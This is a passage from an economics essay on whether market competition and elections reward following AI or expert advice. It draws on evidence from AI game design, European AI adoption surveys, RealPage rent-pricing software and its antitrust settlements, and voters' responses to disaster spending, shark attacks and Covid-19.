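The producers would have learned much more slowly from sales alone. The AI led amateurs by 0.31 standard deviations, so under the earlier two-standard-error rule, an amateur would have had to sell about 83 games and compare them with 83 of the AI's to tell this lead from luck. A professional would have needed about 310 of each. Firms may change their minds about AI faster when they can inspect its work before choosing, as these producers could, than when they can't, as with a factory site.

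Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing deference, but the producers weren't rejecting the AI's idea for the game they were working on, since they saw one only after finishing a game. Those who had watched the AI could apply what they learned to their next game, and customers rated these later games as more creative and more polished. Customers still paid less for them than for the AI's. The AI's messages to the coding agent totaled 235 words, compared with 89 for a professional's and 60 for an amateur's. So the people may have done worse partly because coming up with ideas is tiring, and a designer with a week to spare might do better.

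Human judgement seemed to help the stronger Kenyan owners but not the game designers. The three-year gap between the AI systems may explain most of this difference, but the two groups also differed in what they knew. A Kenyan shopkeeper knows which of her customers pay late and when the power fails, and the assistant had that information only if she provided it. A game designer knew nothing about the customers that the AI couldn't infer, and everything about the game was in the code. If this is right, overriding an AI does the most harm where the person has no private knowledge to contribute.

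Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether customers would pay extra for human work by telling some of them who had designed each game. This made no real difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when customers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. The researchers accept that a personal relationship between designer and customer might have had more effect than a label.

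The market had no firms, and nobody could go bankrupt. Nearly nine in ten producers enjoyed the work at least moderately, so under real competition of this kind, some might well carry on for less money and leave more slowly, as musicians and novelists presumably do.

### How much firms use AI

A firm that refuses AI advice is in danger only if enough of its competitors take it. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports on AI adoption in twelve European Union countries, using a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In June 2025, about 28% of firms had invested in AI, ranging from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria. Only 9% of firms reported significant use of AI, while 29% used it moderately, 32% very infrequently and 30% not at all. The paper describes adoption in the United States as broadly similar.

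The share of firms using AI is changing fast. In a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees, it rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, to more than a quarter. The figure also depends on which firms a survey covers and how it words the question. In a European Union survey of firms with at least ten employees, only 8.2% of firms in Italy used AI in the same year.

Italian firms were not spending much on AI, either. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median firm making extensive use of AI put 4% of its investment into advanced technologies in 2024. The median for extensive users of robots was 15.5%.

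None of these figures measures how often firms follow AI advice. But if more than three-fifths of firms used AI rarely or never, a firm that refused AI advice in 2025 was mostly competing with firms that took little or none.

### Learning what competitors are doing

Firms might follow AI advice because they fear that their rivals already do. To measure this, Cullen and colleagues added an experiment to the Bank of Italy survey. About 3,000 firms guessed what share of similar firms used AI or robots. Most guessed too low, by about 25 percentage points on average. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true share and asked all the firms about their plans for 2027.

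The information raised the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no significant effect on plans for AI. The estimated effect was a rise of 2.1 percentage points for AI that makes predictions and a fall of 0.2 points for AI that generates text or images. These estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of five to seven points, about as large as the effect on robots.

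Several things could explain the difference. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, so fewer were left to persuade. Most users of AI were only experimenting with it, which may have made their example less alarming. The message also gave a combined figure for AI and robots, so a manufacturer might reasonably have taken it as news about robots.

A larger follow-up that asked only about AI had a different result. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in late 2025 and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Firms that received the information planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% for the others. A single message therefore raised the planned share by about a fifth, so the Italian result does not show that firms ignore their rivals' use of AI.

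Nearly all of the effect came from news about domestic firms. A firm that came to expect one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI raised its own planned share by 0.57 points, while its expectations about foreign firms made no significant difference. The response was stronger in less concentrated domestic markets, which would be expected if firms were acting partly out of fear of competitors. But firms may also have taken their neighbours' investment as evidence that AI works in conditions like their own. The Italian experiment couldn't separate these motives. Its response on robots was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

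The message included no information about whether AI had made anyone money. Firms planned to spend more because others had. This is the imitation Alchian described, except that these firms hadn't seen whether the rivals they copied had succeeded. Such pressure could spread AI use well before any firm that refuses AI has lost a customer, and could spread it almost as much if the technology were useless. The pressure is also to spend on AI rather than to follow its advice, since a firm that hears how many of its rivals have bought AI still doesn't know how many of them do what it recommends.

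Both experiments recorded plans, which firms often drop. Competition doesn't always worry managers. Cullen and colleagues cite an experiment by Abebe and others on management training in Ethiopia, in which firms did not feel threatened by their competitors. In Germany, by contrast, Menkhoff found that firms adopted more AI after learning about both its productivity gains and how widely their industry used it.

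### When a rival's better forecasts do no harm

The displacement claim assumes that a firm without AI loses money as its rivals adopt it. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) shows that this need not be true. It models AI as a way of predicting demand, so firms with AI know how much customers will want before they hire workers, while other firms have to hire without knowing.

In his worked example, a firm that makes *q* units pays *q*² in wages, so at a price *P* its profit is *Pq* − *q*². Profit is highest at *q* = *P*/2, where it equals *P*²/4. The price equals demand minus the total output of all firms. Suppose demand is 1 in a bad year and 2 in a good year, each equally likely.

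1. Without AI, firms plan for the average price, which works out at 1. Each makes 0.5 units every year.
2. The price is then 0.5 in a bad year and 1.5 in a good one, and each firm's average profit is 0.25.
3. If one small firm gets perfect forecasts, it makes 0.25 units in bad years and 0.75 in good ones. Its average profit is 0.3125, a quarter more than its rivals'.
4. As more firms get forecasts, they all cut output in bad years and raise it in good years. The price therefore varies less, and there is less to gain from predicting it.

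| Share of firms with forecasts | Average profit with forecasts | Average profit without |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.278 | 0.25 |

Firms without forecasts earn the same throughout, because the average price never changes. If a forecasting system costs 0.04 per period, firms will adopt it until half of them have it. At that point, both kinds of firm earn 0.25 after costs and neither has a reason to change. This kind of frequency dependence also protected the coffee chain that ignored its software, but here the firms that follow the forecasts steady the market for everybody by making good decisions.

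The exact balance depends on how output responds to labour. In Gans's model, output rises with labour raised to a power *α*, which is ½ in the example. If *α* is higher, so that labour matters more to production, firms with forecasts produce more on average. This lowers the average price and the profits of firms without forecasts, as the displacement claim predicts. If *α* is below ½, firms with forecasts produce less on average, and firms without them earn more as their rivals adopt AI.

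Firms without AI may get the forecast for free. When enough firms with AI expect a good year, they hire more workers and push up wages. A firm without AI that notices the higher wages can guess that other firms expect a good year. An investor who holds the whole market similarly benefits from other people's forecasts.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that forecasts are perfect and that firms always act on them, and it covers only prediction. Gans accepts the usual view that a technology that simply lowers costs will hurt firms that don't adopt it, so his result doesn't apply to a call centre that refuses automation. In the long run, when firms can also change how much capital they use, he finds that AI generally lowers prices, which would presumably bring back some of the pressure. Still, the model shows that firms can profit from better decisions without threatening rivals that go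 without AI.

### Looking for the closures

None of these experiments measured whether refusing AI advice makes a firm more likely to close. The Kenyan trial followed revenue and profit for two months, the game market had no firms in it, and the two surveys recorded plans. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Babina and others as a reason to think that investing in AI can increase a firm's sales and market value, but a firm that grows more slowly than its rivals may stay open for decades.

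Simply comparing the closure rates of adopters and non-adopters would be misleading, because better-run firms are probably more likely to adopt AI. Suppose half of all firms are well run and 4% of them close each year, while 12% of badly run firms do. If 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones adopt AI, and it has no effect on closures, 6% of adopters and 9.3% of non-adopters will close each year.

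New firms make the comparison even harder. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition regulators, describes the effect of AI on these markets as under-researched. It suggests that AI may let small teams enter markets that used to require a large skilled workforce. Established firms might then lose business to newcomers that took AI advice from the start, without any established firm having changed. But according to the note, large firms are also likely to find the initial costs easier to bear. They may also buy challengers before these become a threat, and the records might count those acquisitions as closures.

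Randomised experiments avoid the problem of better firms adopting AI more. The European experiment used a message to raise planned AI spending by 1.8% of investment in a randomly chosen half of its firms, so researchers could in principle compare closures in the two halves later. But the sample is probably too small to show an effect. If about 9% of firms close each year, two standard errors for the difference between the halves come to two percentage points, and the message is unlikely to have changed closures by that much. To detect a change of half a point, researchers would need about 53,000 firms.

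Even that would be a study of spending on AI. To study deference, someone would have to change how often managers can override the system. A company with hundreds of branches could give every branch the same software and choose at random which managers were free to reject its recommendations. If the restricted branches earned more, that would be good evidence that overriding reduced earnings, at least for that software and those decisions. It wouldn't show that overriding puts a company out of business, because head office decides which branches to close.

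## Landlords, petrol stations and pricing software

In Gans's model, firms without AI forecasts earned the same however many rivals had them. Pricing software can benefit sellers who ignore it. If following the software's recommendations means charging more, some of its users' customers will go to these sellers, who may then earn more than they did before the software existed. American apartment buildings and German petrol stations provide some evidence of when this happens.

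### How the software recommends a rent

American apartment owners often hire a management company to run their buildings and set the rents. Many of these companies license pricing software from RealPage, a Texas firm. Its products include YieldStar, a newer version called AI Revenue Management, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in 2017. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings.

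The software forecasts supply and demand for each type of apartment and estimates how many renters a higher rent would drive away, partly from rent data that other landlords supply. It then recommends a rent, and the manager's screen offers two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". RealPage says that landlords may follow, modify or ignore the recommendation. Managers reportedly accept it 80–90% of the time (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). RealPage doesn't publish the details of the calculation, so most of these managers are deferring to advice they can't fully check.

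### Two guesthouses and one adviser

Suppose that two guesthouses, A and B, stand on the same street with 50 rooms each. An occupied room costs £15 a night in cleaning and laundry, and each guesthouse has fixed costs of £400 a night. Each one lets

60 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

rooms. Without an adviser, both charge £30, since neither could earn more by changing its price alone. An adviser then recommends £36, which would be better for both if both charged it.

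| | Price (A, B) | Rooms let (A, B) | Nightly profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the advice | £30, £30 | 30, 30 | £50, £50 |
| Only A follows it | £36, £30 | 18, 36 | −£22, £140 |
| Both follow it | £36, £36 | 24, 24 | £104, £104 |
| Software halves A's cleaning costs instead | £26, £29 | 37, 28 | £284.50, −£8 |

When only A follows the advice, A starts to lose money and B nearly triples its profit without doing anything. If competition removes a guesthouse here, it removes A, the one that followed the advice. B would gain even with only 32 rooms, because it could fill them at £32 each and make £144.

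In the last row, the software schedules A's cleaners so well that an occupied room costs £7.50 instead of £15. A can now profit from a lower price, so it charges £26, and the best B can do in reply is £29. B has fewer guests, each paying less, and loses £8 a night. Changing its price again won't help. If it bought the same software, both guesthouses would charge £25 and make £212.50, so this time B is under real pressure to adopt. (With fixed costs of £300, nobody in the table would make a loss, and the pressure would show up only as lower profit.)

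An adviser that recommended £36 to its first customer might soon lose that customer. For this reason, the economist Joseph Harrington has argued that outside software firms have an incentive to recommend competitive prices, at least if they want more users. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices become more profitable as more users join, so they may help a software firm keep its existing customers.

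### Petrol stations with one adopter or two

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from the stations' prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in measures that indicate automated pricing. If a station had changed its price a few times a day for years and then began changing it constantly, software would be a likely explanation. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

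Like firms that adopt AI, the petrol stations that adopted pricing software might have done better even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it, since a head office is unlikely to choose software because of conditions on one street.

The effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays, depended on the competition:

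- Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting.
- In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when only one adopted.
- When both adopted, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues. A margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents.

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no competitor should have benefited too. They didn't, which suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations that used it.

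A lone adopter apparently avoided guesthouse A's mistake. If it had raised its price while its rival's stayed the same, the average margin in the market should have risen, and it didn't. So the German results don't show that refusers gained from a rival's high prices or that they suffered. But profit also depends on sales, and a refuser could have gained or lost customers at an unchanged margin.

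### Better forecasts or coordinated rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim collected information by hand on which software landlords used, from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles. They matched this information to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about a third of which belonged to companies that used pricing software.

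Higher rents could mean that the software noticed rising demand sooner than people did. They could also mean that it was setting rents to maximise its users' combined profit, which is what Calder-Wang and Kim mean by coordination. The two explanations predict different patterns:

| | Users compared with non-users in a slump | Users compared with non-users in a boom | As more neighbours use the same software |
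|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordination | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Users' rents rise and their occupancy falls |

The evidence supports both better forecasting and coordination. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than landlords of similar buildings nearby, which better forecasting would explain but coordination would not. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. Users also charged more and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, as coordination would predict. The number of neighbours using a different company's software made no clear difference.

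Strong demand can't easily explain the neighbourhood pattern, because popular neighbourhoods should have had fuller buildings. High running costs could, since a building that costs more to run will charge more and fill fewer apartments. To address the cost explanation, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.3%, so landlords have a lot to gain from doing so.

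Calder-Wang and Kim used these estimates to work out how much landlords would add to their costs if each maximised its own profit, and how much if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rents gives two estimates of the buildings' running costs. Under the right assumption, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to how much competition a building faced. Before the 2017 takeover, the joint-profit assumption fitted better within each group of users, those with RealPage's software and those with LRO. The test found no clear sign of coordination between the two groups, and for 2018–2019 it could not clearly separate full coordination from competition.

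The difference between the two markups was about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across the 4.2 million American apartments whose landlords used the software, that comes to about $105 million a month, or roughly $1.25 billion a year. (Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their monthly figure.)

None of this shows that landlords agreed to anything. The software might have produced high rents by accident, for instance by underestimating how many renters would leave. Sharing data can also change rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are trying to separate that effect from coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

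### What happened to the landlords who refused

According to the same model, landlords without the software had markups 49% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011, when they were slow to cut rents, and 29% below it in 2016–2019, when they were slow to raise them.

Mistakes of that size may matter less when a rival is charging too much. If A charges £36, guesthouse B's most profitable markup over its cleaning costs is £16.50. If B adds only £11.70, which is 29% too little, it still makes about £99 a night, nearly twice what it made by pricing perfectly before A had an adviser. If A had stayed at £30, the same mistake would have cost B most of its profit. Real landlords may have benefited less, but Calder-Wang and Kim also expect that coordination among users led other landlords to raise their rents.

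An apartment building rarely disappears because its manager charges the wrong rent. The owner is more likely to hire another management company, so owners do the selecting among managers. Competition for this work looks fairly strong, since the 50 largest companies run only 23% of American apartments. But a good or bad year in the local economy can easily hide the effect of a manager's pricing, because even the full $25 is less than 2% of a $1,500 rent.

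We can't tell from the data whether owners dismissed managers who went without the software, because the data list only the company that ran each building in 2019. The 20 largest management companies had all adopted it by then, but that may be because adopters grew or because large companies were readier to buy software. Buildings that used it were also newer on average, so some of its spread may have come from new construction rather than from managers changing their minds. About 96.5% of customers renewed in 2019.

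### Accepting the software but overriding its prices

A landlord can also license the software and reject some of its recommendations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tested the effect of this freedom in an experiment where people played competing sellers and chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. In one version, the algorithm set the price itself, and when both sellers chose it, they always charged the monopoly price of 4, because the algorithm started by colluding and never undercut its rival. In another version, the algorithm only recommended prices, and the average price when both sellers used it was about 2.5.

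So overriding can remove much of the benefit of a common adviser. The participants also used the algorithm less as the experiment went on, and once they were experienced, pairs with no algorithm charged higher prices than the other groups. This fits the guesthouse example, in which following the advice is a poor choice unless the rival follows it too. It also suggests that RealPage's reported acceptance rate matters a lot, because landlords who rejected half of its recommendations probably could not have kept rents above the competitive level for long.

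Hotels and Airbnb hosts lose money sooner from a bad override, because they can't sell last night's empty room. But the revenue a seller loses by overriding is a poor guide to whether it will survive. Suppose guesthouse A lists its rooms on a website that takes a share of its revenue, and rival guesthouse B charges £30. If A also charges £30, it lets 30 rooms for £900. Its revenue is highest at £22.50, when it lets 45 rooms for £1,012.50, so the website has a reason to recommend that price. But each room A lets costs £15 to clean, so A would have £337.50 left before fixed costs at £22.50, compared with £450 at £30. If A overrides the website and charges £30, it gives up 11% of its revenue and stays in profit.

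To find out whether hosts leave a platform because they override its price suggestions, researchers would need to know the hosts' bookings, their costs and how often they overrode the suggestions. They would also need to know why hosts left, since someone who lets a spare room may stop because a child has moved back home.

### The case against RealPage

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, as Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six management companies to the case.

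The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on one of the six, Willow Bridge, sets out two main allegations. The first is that landlords gave RealPage confidential information every day, such as the terms of signed leases, for use in pricing their competitors' apartments. The second is that landlords agreed to align their pricing by adopting the software, and that Willow Bridge in particular agreed to use it as RealPage had designed it. The department did not claim that landlords had promised to accept every recommendation.

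Some of the pressure to keep rents high came from the design of RealPage's software. ProPublica reports that RealPage's settlement requires the company to remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align prices among competitors. A manager who accepted the software's recommendation in a weak market might therefore have cut rents too little without deciding to.

The judge in the renters' case gave some legal weight to landlords' freedom to refuse the software's recommendations. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court declined to treat the case as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects, partly because landlords had not handed pricing over completely and nothing enforced the alleged scheme.

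Most of the large claims have since ended in settlements, without the defendants admitting wrongdoing:

- A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to WSOC-TV, RealPage may no longer use confidential information to help landlords set rents.
- Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, agreed in July 2026 to avoid any pricing software that uses other landlords' private data. Its own software may not combine data from buildings with different owners.
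- On 15 October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved payments of $359.9 million to renters by 41 landlords and management companies. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* puts the estimated overcharges at 2–13%, depending on the market, and says that the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue.

The law is still unsettled. In September 2026 a group of states argued that the federal settlement with RealPage did not end their own claims against the company, according to *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (Monterose, 2026). New Jersey has passed a law regulating algorithmic rent-setting. Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that federal appeals courts increasingly disagree about when companies that share a pricing platform break the law.

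Lawsuits can make following an adviser more expensive than ignoring it, but these payments were modest. The $359.9 million paid equals about three and a half months of the extra markup across all users, which Calder-Wang and Kim estimate at $105 million a month. This comparison is rough because the 41 companies that paid did not receive all of that markup and also had legal bills.

### When a common adviser protects those who ignore it

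When competing sellers share an adviser whose advice is profitable only if rivals follow it too, competition is less likely to eliminate those who ignore it. The sellers who follow the advice keep prices high, so one who ignores it can survive despite high costs or poor pricing. This protection is greatest when most of the market follows the advice but customers can easily switch to a seller who doesn't.

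Selection is stronger when the advice helps each follower whatever its rivals do, and when followers use that advantage to take customers. Software that cuts costs will usually help in this way. Better forecasts may do so less reliably, as in Gans's model.

RealPage's software seems to have given both kinds of advice at once. In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used it, it mainly helped users cut their rents faster, which put landlords with empty apartments and outdated prices at a disadvantage. By 2019 coordination had a much larger effect, and landlords without the software faced less competitive pressure from those who used it. If the settlements end the coordination but leave the forecasting, those landlords will lose the protection of their neighbours' high rents and may find it harder to ignore the software than they did while it was under investigation.

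## Elected governments judged by voters

Voters can remove a government only at an election, usually by choosing among a few candidates who differ on dozens of issues, whereas the owner of an apartment building can dismiss a manager at any time and for a single reason. The state or city also carries on whoever wins, so selection can favour good advice only if voters reward leaders for taking it. Disaster policy provides unusually direct evidence on whether they do, because experts have long advised governments to spend more of their money on preventing damage, and researchers can check how people voted afterwards.

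### Relief wins votes and levees don't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for more than 3,000 American counties. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with its own record at other elections and removed national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as how Republican or flood-prone they are, can't explain the results by themselves.

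Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error rules out an effect more than about a seventh as large as relief's.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth:

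1. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. Across the country, 1% of that spending was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that is $49.4 million.
3. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
4. Flood defences wear out, and money saved later is worth less today. With 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before. The savings in all future cycles add up to about $15.

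The $15 figure is much less certain than it looks. The margin of error in the first step allows anything from about $3 to $27, though even $3 back on each dollar would be a good investment. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the figure is an average, and that the next project may do less good than the last if governments start with the most urgent ones.

Presidents and Congress instead reduced spending on preparedness relative to relief. In the years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it spent 1 cent, or 5 cents including grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism.

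### Too slow or too hard to see?

The obvious explanation is that feedback is delayed. A relief cheque arrives within months, while a levee's benefit becomes visible only in a flood. If a serious flood has a 5% chance of happening each year, a new levee has an 81% chance of going untested for a whole four-year term. Voters would then be making the same mistake as the impatient selector who removed a firm in year four, before its investment had paid off.

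Healy and Malhotra's own tests give this explanation little support. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Relief spending had about the same effect whether the researchers counted only the last year before the election or the last three, so voters weren't just forgetting older spending. Where a disaster struck, the president's party did no better in counties that had received more preparedness money in the previous cycle. These tests aren't conclusive, since a levee finished within one term may not face a flood until later, when a different party may be in office.

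Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. A farmer knows that he received a cheque, but nobody can identify the house that would have flooded without a levee. A president who neglects levees is therefore protected, like a football coach who punts too often, because few people can see the mistake.

Voters may like prevention more than these results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. They also described to respondents hypothetical governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.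 It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

People may be more far-sighted in a survey than in a voting booth, but Gilens and colleagues also found some evidence of far-sightedness in real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of eleven disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, a success rate similar to that of legislature-referred measures in general.

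These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. The survey respondents knew what each governor had spent because the researchers told them, and people voting on a ballot measure decide the question directly. In a presidential election, few people know how much Washington has spent on their county's drainage. Gilens and colleagues suspect the problem is this lack of publicity, made worse by politicians who underestimate how much the public wants prevention. If they are right, a leader who ignores good advice on floods escapes punishment at the polls because voters don't find out, even though most would side with the experts.

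Attention can also fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were worded differently, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

European studies have found similar results. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020 and found that a natural disaster reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans limited the damage to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for them. Morvan (2025), in *Are natural disasters political events for municipalities?*, found that mayors lost less support after a disaster if the national government had officially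 declared one, which entitles residents to insurance compensation. Mayors politically aligned with the national government were more likely to get the declaration, so they were protected partly by their political ties. After Germany's 2021 floods, incumbents who promised money for reconstruction gained votes, according to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*.

### Sharks and the president

If voters also punish leaders for bad luck, elections will remove some who took good advice and keep some who didn't. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast. President Woodrow Wilson sought re-election that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared four beach counties with the rest of the state and estimated that the attacks cost Wilson about 3 percentage points of the vote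 in the beach counties.

Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They also repeated the comparison between coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases where a state held a presidential election without a shark attack. The test gave a false alarm in 27% of these cases, while a sound test would do so in about 5%. In 32% of them, the gap was at least as large as New Jersey's. Coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks.

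Achen and Bartels (2018) reply in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that they never expected an ordinary shark attack to affect an election. The attacks of 1916 left resorts three-quarters empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Achen and Bartels also defend their choice of counties. For example, they left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had fallen out with Wilson and worked against him in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline. They respond to the false alarms by arguing that finding other causes of coastal swings elsewhere doesn't show that sharks had no effect in New Jersey.

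That is true, but if coastal and inland counties often move apart by 3 points anyway, a 3-point gap in one state in one year is weak evidence for any particular cause. Achen and Bartels make a stronger point when they say that sharks were only one example. They had also studied droughts and wet spells across the whole twentieth century and found that voters punished the party in power for them most of the time, a result that Fowler and Hall's article does not address. Research on the sharks continues with *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the 1916 election and the damage to tourism.

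Luck has a much bigger effect in close races than in safe ones. Suppose following good advice earns a leader one extra percentage point of the vote, and luck typically moves the result by 3 points. In an otherwise even race, the extra point raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 63%. A leader who expects 55% of the vote would win 95% of the time without the advice and 98% with it. A government with a safe majority can ignore good advice at very little risk.

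### When it makes sense to react to a hurricane

Voters may have good reason to turn against a leader after a disaster, even if the disaster itself was bad luck. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) point out that nobody can see how well a governor has prepared for a hurricane until one arrives, so sensible voters will use what they learn from it to judge the governor.

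Suppose that 60% of governors are competent, compared with 50% of challengers, and that competent governors always prepare well. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every governor, since each is more likely to be competent than the challenger. With a hurricane, they see who prepared, keep the competent 60% and replace the rest. A researcher would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate from 100% to 60%, even though no voter blamed anyone for the weather. The hurricane would also raise the share of competent governors from 60% to 80%, because half of the replacements would be competent.

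Ashworth and colleagues show that a disaster can either help or hurt an incumbent's chances of re-election. Extra information tends to hurt incumbents whom voters would otherwise have kept and to help those they would otherwise have removed. A disaster makes no difference only in the special case where it worsens results by the same amount under good and bad leaders, because voters can then allow for the damage and judge the leader as if nothing had happened. Earlier researchers treated this case as the general rule, so they took any reaction to a disaster as a sign that voters were irrational.

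This argument supports the hope that elections favour well-advised leaders only if voters can tell from a flood who had listened to the engineers. To do that, they have to judge how much damage the flood would have done under somebody else. A terrible storm can put half a town's streets under water even if the mayor is excellent. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded earlier preparedness, even where disasters followed, which suggests that American voters rarely make this judgement, or at least that they don't credit the president.

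### Looking over the border

Comparing a government with its neighbours is one way to separate leadership from luck. In *Incumbent Behavior*, Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) studied American states from 1960 to 1988 and found that governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Voters seem to have reasoned that if every state in the region was raising taxes, the cause was probably something like a recession. Governors who could run again took account of their neighbours' tax changes when setting their own, while those barred by term limits did not.

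Voters can notice the benefit of good advice much sooner if they compare their state with a similar neighbour that ignored it. Suppose the advice adds half a percentage point a year to a state's economic growth, while national booms and slumps typically move growth by 2 points a year and local luck moves it by another half point. By the earlier two-standard-error rule, voters who looked only at their own state's record would need 68 years to notice the benefit, even if they knew what growth to expect without the advice. Comparing the two states would cancel out the national ups and downs, so voters would need only 8 years, or two terms.

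Comparing a governor with a neighbouring one helps voters only if the two behave differently. If every governor in a region ignores the same good advice, all their states do equally badly and no governor stands out, just as no football club fell behind while all of them punted. If every state instead followed the same AI system, and it was wrong about, say, how much to spend on prisons, voters comparing states would treat the damage as a shared misfortune. Taxes are also unusually easy to compare, because newspapers report the rates. A voter would have much more trouble finding out how well a neighbouring state maintains its dams.

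### Leaders who departed from expert advice in the pandemic

Studies disagree about how Covid-19 infections affected support for those in office, even though the pandemic looks like a natural test. Experts gave urgent advice in public, leaders visibly accepted or rejected it, and results appeared within weeks.

Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election*, found that Donald Trump lost more support in counties with more cases. These counties also differed in other ways, so the researchers also used the share of workers employed in meat-processing plants, where the virus spread easily, to isolate differences in infection that had little to do with politics. They calculated that Trump would probably have won with 5% fewer cases. In the Netherlands, by contrast, Dominik Schraff (2021) found in *Political trust during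 the Covid-19 pandemic* that trust in political institutions rose as infections did.

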